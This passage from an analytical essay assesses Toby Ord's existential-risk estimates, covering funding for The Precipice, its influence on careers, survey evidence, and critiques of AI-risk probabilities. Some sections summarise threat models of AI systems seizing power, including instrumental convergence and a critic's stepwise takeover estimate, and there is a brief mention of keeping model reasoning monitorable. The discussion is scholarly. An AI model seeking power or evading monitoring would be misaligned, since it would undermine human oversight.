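Ord also puts more faith in moral norms than most people who write about AI. He said that intellectuals in the decades around 1900 widely assumed societies would breed better humans once they knew how. Societies now know how, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. He would like AI researchers to feel the same way about making a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. The analogy is weak in one respect, because no large company depends on human cloning for its revenue. Ord's better example is women's suffrage, because the men who held nearly all the power gave some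 of it up, partly, he thinks, out of a sense of justice.

Ord's uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive also shapes his policy advice. He told Wiblin that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. He wants governments to prepare for early arrival and also to begin work on treaties and institutions that take a decade to build. These recommendations do not depend on the one-in-ten estimate. Readers who knew Ord only from these recent essays and interviews would see him as a fairly practical writer on AI policy.

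### Money for the book

Philanthropists have demonstrably paid to spread Ord's ideas. It is much harder to show that his estimates led them to fund AI safety.

The main funder was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its first award for *The Precipice* dates from January 2020, two months before publication, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Support for The Precipice*. Open Philanthropy recommended the award as part of its existing work on global catastrophic risks, so its interest in such risks cannot have begun with the book. The largest award, Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest — The Precipice Essay Contest (2021)*, paid for prizes, reviewers and copies to mail to contestants. The contest received more money in 2023 and again through Good Ventures' *Eon Essay Contest — The Precipice Essay Contest (2024)*.

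| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | $38,350 | Promotion of the book | Good Ventures |
| After January 2020 | $9,931 | Copies for a Stanford conference on existential risks | Good Ventures |
| October 2021 | $195,470 | Essay contest | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2023 | $73,000 | Essay contest | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2024 | $76,382 | Essay contest | Good Ventures |

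The grants total about $393,000, a generous budget for promoting a philosophy book. Open Philanthropy had offered up to $24,000 for the Stanford copies, and the smaller sum in the table may be what the organisers claimed. But none of the grant descriptions mentions Ord's estimates of one in six or one in ten, and none gives his risk table as a reason for funding AI safety.

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had much larger plans. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), its staff expected to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. They listed the safe development of AI as their first interest and catastrophic biological risks as their second. Ord's table has the same two at the top, in the same order, but this is poor evidence that the fund took its priorities from him, because anyone who had spent time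 at FHI would have ranked them the same way.

### Careers

80,000 Hours is the main way the book reaches people who are choosing a career. Ord is one of its trustees, and his 2025 interview about inference was his fourth on its podcast. The organisation also gave the book its own page, which offered anyone who joined the newsletter a free copy and news of opportunities to work on existential risk.

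80,000 Hours spent $1.04 million on free books in 2022, when its newsletter gained 167,000 subscribers, compared with 30,000 the year before. Its head of marketing thought that most of the value came from people reading the books, rather than from the incentive to sign up. 80,000 Hours said subscribers could choose Ord's *The Precipice*, *Doing Good Better* or the organisation's own career guide. Without a count for each title, it is unclear how much of the money was spent on Ord's book.

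Students also encounter the book through conferences and the essay contest, where entrants have to engage with Ord's argument. The 2025 round was open to people aged 13 to 24, with prizes of up to $15,000, according to College Board's *Eon Essay Contest on The Precipice*.

The surveys include closely related questions, but none that directly measures how many of these readers went on to work in AI safety because of the book.

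| Survey | Respondents | Most relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217, by invitation | Leading influences include FHI and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer |
| EA Survey, 2020 | 1,912 answered the question | 9% first heard of effective altruism from a book, article or blog post |
| EA Survey, 2022 | Over 3,500 in the whole survey | 13.1% first heard of it from a book, article or blog post |
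| 80,000 Hours users, 2022 | Recruited through its own channels, advertising and social media | 61% called 80,000 Hours the most influential effective altruist resource for their career |

Open Philanthropy ran the most detailed survey. Its staff invited people they expected to do a great deal of good, mostly in longtermist work, and asked them to rate 34 organisations, bodies of writing and discussion groups. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* names the influences that did well on several measures, and neither Ord nor *The Precipice* is among them. Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure, to avoid embarrassing the rest, so Rose's list does not show where Ord ranked or whether he was one of the 34.

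The survey's timing would have lowered Ord's measured influence in any case. Respondents answered between September and November 2020, six to eight months after *The Precipice* came out, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. 80,000 Hours finds that people take about two years, on average, to change their career plans after first hearing of the organisation. If readers of the book took about as long, hardly any would have changed their plans before the survey.

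The survey had other problems. It took respondents two or three hours, and Open Philanthropy designed it with advice from leaders of some of the organisations it covered, including FHI. It recorded success stories but very little from people who had drifted away. The wording of the questions also affected the results. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted.

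The EA Surveys are larger and open to anyone in the movement. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that personal contacts (16%) and 80,000 Hours (13%) introduced more people to effective altruism than all books, articles and blog posts together. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, respondents who had discovered effective altruism through a book most often named one by Singer, followed by William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. Singer and MacAskill still led in 2024, and Ord was not among the five most-mentioned authors.

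*The Precipice* evidently wasn't a major way into effective altruism, and by 2024 it had been out for four years, so its timing no longer explains this. But someone who discovered the movement through Singer's writing on poverty, read Ord three years later and switched to AI safety would still name Singer when asked how they first found it. Ord's book may be best at persuading people who are already interested, and a question about first contact doesn't measure that.

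The 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours came closer, since respondents could tick the people and books that had influenced their careers. However, the summary its staff wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism focuses on organisations. It also reports that 59% of respondents considered AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems, but 80,000 Hours had recruited many of them through its own newsletter and podcast, where they would have heard that view.

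Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give a reason why surveys struggle to isolate one author's influence. They examined four activities through which the field attracts people and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that the people involved then carry the ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ord's book has featured in at least two of the four, through career advice and prize competitions. A student might receive it free from 80,000 Hours, write about it for a prize funded by Open Philanthropy, hear Ord on the podcast and later join a safety team. If a survey asked what made the difference, the student could truthfully answer "80,000 Hours".

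## Assessments by critics and supporters

Some critics think Ord's estimates are far too high, or that such risks cannot be quantified. Others worry more about how people use a figure like one in ten than about whether it is right. These complaints are easy to confuse, but an estimate's accuracy does not determine whether it skews people's priorities.

### What one in six means

The data scientist Steven Stern pointed out in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* that Ord's probabilities cannot be checked the way a weather forecaster's can. If a forecaster gives a one-in-six chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about one in six of them, but human extinction would happen only once and leave no one to check the forecast. Stern suggested reading Ord's table of risks as a ranking. Even where data exist, estimates can differ widely. Ord puts the risk from asteroids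 at one in a million per century, while Jean-Marc Salotti calculated about one in 300 million from the history of impacts on the moon.

Ord uses his table as more than a ranking, however. Ranks can't be added together, so his total of one in six would mean nothing if the table only ranked the risks. His numbers make more sense as degrees of belief, where the size of the gap between 10% and 0.1% matters as well as the order. But degrees of belief can be unreasonable, and Stern's main complaint is that hardly any evidence could correct Ord's. Stern also suspected that the figure of one in six works mostly through its psychological effect, since one in 100 might feel small enough to ignore and one in three might cause panic.

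The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fuller case against using such numbers in government, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but the industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals are poor guides to losing control of a superintelligent machine. Deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that they would probably give a very low estimate, but only for today's technology. A second way is to use a reliable model. This works for asteroids because scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but AI has no equivalent.

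That leaves personal judgement, which could still earn trust through a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain why such a record is hard to establish for rare events. If one forecaster is perfect and another is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%, telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule. The number needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability she will give, so the problem is milder for a figure as large as Ord's. Identifying a forecaster who never went below 10% would take about 10,000 forecasts. Ord's table has eleven, excluding the totals, and they cover the century to 2120.

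Ord defends using rough numbers on the grounds that vague words mislead more. A reader who hears that AI poses a "serious risk" might think of 1% or of 50%. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which is higher than Ord's estimate. They take this as proof that people turn vague fears into numbers and then back into vague fears. But the example also supports Ord, because others could see how strange her idea of optimism was only after she gave the number.

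Ord also replied that even a one in 100 chance would make AI a global priority. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications, possibly including a halt to AI development, which is why they want better grounds for the 1% estimate. They think governments owe people a justification they could reasonably accept before restricting their actions. In the meantime, they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented on their essay that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also work if it is high.

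Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk is hard for officials to use because they need to know how much a given policy would reduce the risk. The closest he comes to an answer is his remark that the total would be about twice as high without a serious response.

### Whether the estimates are too high

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated Ord's two largest risks step by step and arrived at far lower numbers. For AI, the critic held that four things have to happen: somebody builds a system that outperforms people at essentially everything (50%), the system gains the power to displace humanity (10%), it has a reason to do so (10%), and it then either wipes people out or keeps control permanently (10%).

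0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

One critic puts the existential risk from AI at one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in ten. The critic argues that gaining enormous power takes more than intelligence, since Hitler and Stalin, two of Ord's examples of individuals who did so, took over existing institutions and won people's loyalty. The critic adds that an AI system might settle for what is good enough, as humans often do, instead of maximising anything, and that a machine capable of ruling the world might later change its goals.

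Both sides put the first step at 50% and disagree only about the other three, whose product is 0.1% for the critic and 20% for Ord. If those three steps were equally likely, each would have to be about 58% to produce Ord's number. The critic's 10% for the last step looks the hardest to defend, since by then the system already has both the power and the motive to displace humanity. Some of the critic's doubts about the technology are also outdated, such as the claim that deep learning is tied to single tasks and generalises poorly. But even raising the first step to 90% would only bring the critic's total to about one in 1,100.

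The critic puts the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at two in a million. A pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than about 7,000 alive, and its makers could hardly test it on enough people without attracting attention. Ord's estimate of one in 30 also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover, so part of the gap between the two figures comes from this difference in definition.

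Even if both revisions are accepted, Ord's remaining rows still combine to about 5.6%, or one in 18. Nearly all of that comes from "unforeseen" and "other" human-caused risks, the two rows that are hardest for readers to check. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found both surprisingly high.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and shares many of effective altruism's aims, has written a blog series arguing that the movement's leading figures exaggerate existential risks. He began with Ord's estimate of a one in 1,000 existential risk from climate change. A much longer report by John Halstead put the indirect risk nearer one in 100,000. Using Halstead's figure would lower Ord's total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But climate change is among the best-studied risks Ord assessed, and if his estimate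 for it was 100 times too high, readers have some reason to distrust his estimates for risks with less evidence.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the usual argument that AI systems would seize power, which underlies Ord's estimate of AI risk. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek power because it is useful for almost anything. Thorstad argues that the argument needs a strong version of this thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. Power could be useful for most goals without most systems pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity. This is a reason to lower Ord's 20% estimate, but it doesn't show what the new estimate should be, since an unproved thesis can still be likely. It also does little to rule out a human using AI to seize power or people gradually losing control,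 both of which Ord now considers possible routes to disaster.

A June 2026 simulation, posted on the same forum as the critic's essay, illustrated how ranking many uncertain threats tends to put an overestimated one at the top, because errors that inflate a threat's estimate also raise its rank. In the simulation, researchers rank 100 threats and often misjudge each by a factor of 100. The median overestimate of the top threat is about 60,000-fold. The effect is real, but its size depends on the inputs. The simulation assumes that threats with a true probability near one in a million vastly outnumber those near one in 100, so it can't show that AI belongs in the first group.

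The best comparison of Ord's forecasts with other people's comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt all such forecasts, call it the best exercise of its kind.

| Who | Central estimate for AI | Range | Outcome and period |
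|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3–30% (his factor of three) | Existential catastrophe, 100 years from 2020 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 0.25–12% (middle half of answers) | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | About 0–1% (middle half of answers) | Extinction by 2100 |

The definitions explain some of the difference. If half of Ord's 10% were extinction risk, for example, his extinction estimate would be 5%, not far from the experts' estimate but still 13 times the superforecasters'. His estimate would match the superforecasters' only if about 96% of his AI risk consisted of futures in which people survive, and he gives no indication in the book that he meant that.

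Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the experts if they had to choose, because specialists have generally done worse at forecasting. But they acknowledge that a good record on geopolitics may not carry over to a question like this one. The forecasts are also four years old, and more recent figures in public debate tend to be personal statements. UnHerd (2026) reported that when a British MP introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI in September 2026, the campaign behind it cited the heads of AI companies as putting the risk to all human life at 10–25%.

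### How long the danger lasts

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if the risk is as high as Ord believes, this tends to weaken the case for reducing it, though a higher risk would seem to make reducing it more valuable. He extends a model that Ord developed with Thomas Adamczewski.

In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries alone:

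v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, whether the risk was one in six or one in a million. A high risk per century makes this century more dangerous, but it also means humanity would probably not have lasted long afterwards.

Ord answers that the precipice is temporary and that survivors would have a long and fairly safe future. If the risk is one in six this century and one in 1,000 in every later one, eliminating it now is worth about 167 centuries in the same model, rather than one. Ord's argument therefore depends much more on the danger passing than on the exact odds, although journalists have mostly repeated the odds. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass.

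### Anchoring

If Ord's estimates are too high, other people's may be too high as a result. MichaelA noted that Ord's caveats did not mention anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to the first number a person has heard. MichaelA also admitted that merely knowing Ord's views had shifted MichaelA's own "quite significantly" towards them.

This was deference more than anchoring. Ord had thought about the subject for much longer, and it is reasonable to give weight to the views of someone who has. The problem comes when many people defer and then count their agreement as new evidence. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that some of his colleagues gave higher chances and some lower, but that their numbers were similar for many purposes. They had worked together for years, so that similarity isn't independent confirmation. MichaelA proposed that people publish what they would have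 believed without hearing anyone else's estimate.

Many later estimates are close to Ord's 10%. Geoffrey Hinton's range starts there, as does the one that campaigners attributed to the company heads. But ten is a round number, and these people were describing different outcomes over different periods. The clustering also predates Ord, since the FHI survey of 2008 came close to his one in six.

The tournament is evidence against strong anchoring, at least among forecasters. Its medians of 3% and 0.38% came more than two years after the book. Few participants changed their minds even after months of argument, with money offered for persuading others, so it seems unlikely that Ord's table had influenced them much. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tournament's medians may now become the anchor for future forecasters.

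In an online discussion, an AI safety researcher comparing estimates with Ord's said that a series of revised figures was "very anchored" on an initial one in ten. That initial figure seems to have been the researcher's own earlier estimate, so the remark is probably not another example of anchoring on Ord's.

Newcomers are most likely to be anchored because they have no estimate of their own. A fair test would give some of them Ord's chapter with the table and others the chapter without it, then ask both groups for their estimates.

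### Who sets the priorities

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have worked on existential risk, argue that a small, like-minded field defines the risk for everyone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same problem in AI safety without mentioning Ord. Researchers and their funders often live in the same few cities and share friends, offices and partners. Coefficient Giving alone, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. According to the article, one result is that a few ideas dominate without enough outside scrutiny.

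Ord is close to the centre of this network. He is a trustee of 80,000 Hours and a GovAI board member, and Open Philanthropy paid to promote his book. These ties don't make his estimates wrong, but they do mean that approval from within the network should count for less. Outsiders are divided. The superforecasters thought the risk was much lower than Ord did, while Hinton, who came to the subject from mainstream AI research, puts it at least as high.

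The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to longtermism itself, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They group it with other techno-utopian ideologies that they trace to eugenics. They fear that counting trillions of future lives makes harm to people alive today look trivial.

In discussing Ord, The New York Review of Books recounts a thought experiment by his mentor, Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's future. Anyone who accepts this could give a small risk of extinction priority over a near-certain disaster that kills billions.

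Ord's talk of humanity's "potential" has a related weakness. In a review of the book, *If now isn't the most influential time ever, when is?*, Kritika Maheshwari notes that if this potential includes every possible future, it includes centuries of genocide and suffering. Ord could restrict it to good futures, but then somebody has to decide which futures are good. He suggests thinking of humanity as a single agent with its own interests, and Maheshwari replies that humanity has no procedure for making decisions as a group. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's complaint, because without such a procedure a few people can easily end up speaking for humanity.

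Someone who rejects longtermism can still worry about Ord's one-in-ten estimate, because most people alive today would like to avoid being killed or permanently losing control of their future. Torres and Gebru's argument therefore weakens the claim that existential risk outranks everything else much more than it weakens the claim that existential risk deserves serious attention.

Other critics object to the focus on existential risk. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that people who hail AI as a saviour and people who fear it as an existential threat both avoid the question of who is responsible for it. They also take long-term risks seriously, so they disagree partly about emphasis. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and traces those claims into European policy. One of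 its examples is a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the 2023 warning about the "risk of extinction from AI", whose wording came from the Center for AI Safety rather than Ord.

By autumn 2026, much of the criticism targeted AI companies. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argues that as companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. This argument has little bearing on Ord's table of risk estimates, and he could agree with all of it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. This gets the order wrong for Ord's ideas, because FHI was holding conferences on the dangers of AI in 2011, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

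### What supporters credit Ord with

Ord's admirers mostly praise the book without saying what it changed. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Ord for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, called it a "new cornerstone piece in the field of existential risk". The New York Review of Books counted him among the most prominent people thinking systematically about such risks. Maheshwari found the book timely, though she asked how reasonable its concern about AI was. These assessments are good evidence of Ord's reputation, but Perry's institute already worked on existential risk, so his praise can't show that Ord made the subject respectable to people who had dismissed it.

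MichaelA gives an example of how Ord's table helps by putting different risks on one scale. In 2020 MichaelA compared it with the seven problems that 80,000 Hours recommended working on. The list included nuclear security and climate change but not Ord's "other" human-caused risks, such as lasting dystopia and nanotechnology, which he rated together as 20 times as dangerous as either one. MichaelA suggested that 80,000 Hours write about some of these risks, while noting that the table covers only the size of each risk, not how easily people could reduce it. Ord's own policy recommendations also included nothing specific to them.

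Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, is the most senior official among these supporters. In "Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction" (2022), a review of Andrew Leigh's book for *Australian Book Review*, he called Ord's figures "knowledgeable guesstimates" and wanted a better explanation of how they combined into a total risk of one in six. But he thought they were believable and "should concentrate our minds". Evans also wrote that, two years after *The Precipice* was published, it was still hard to alarm anyone but a handful of enthusiasts about AI as a threat to human existence.
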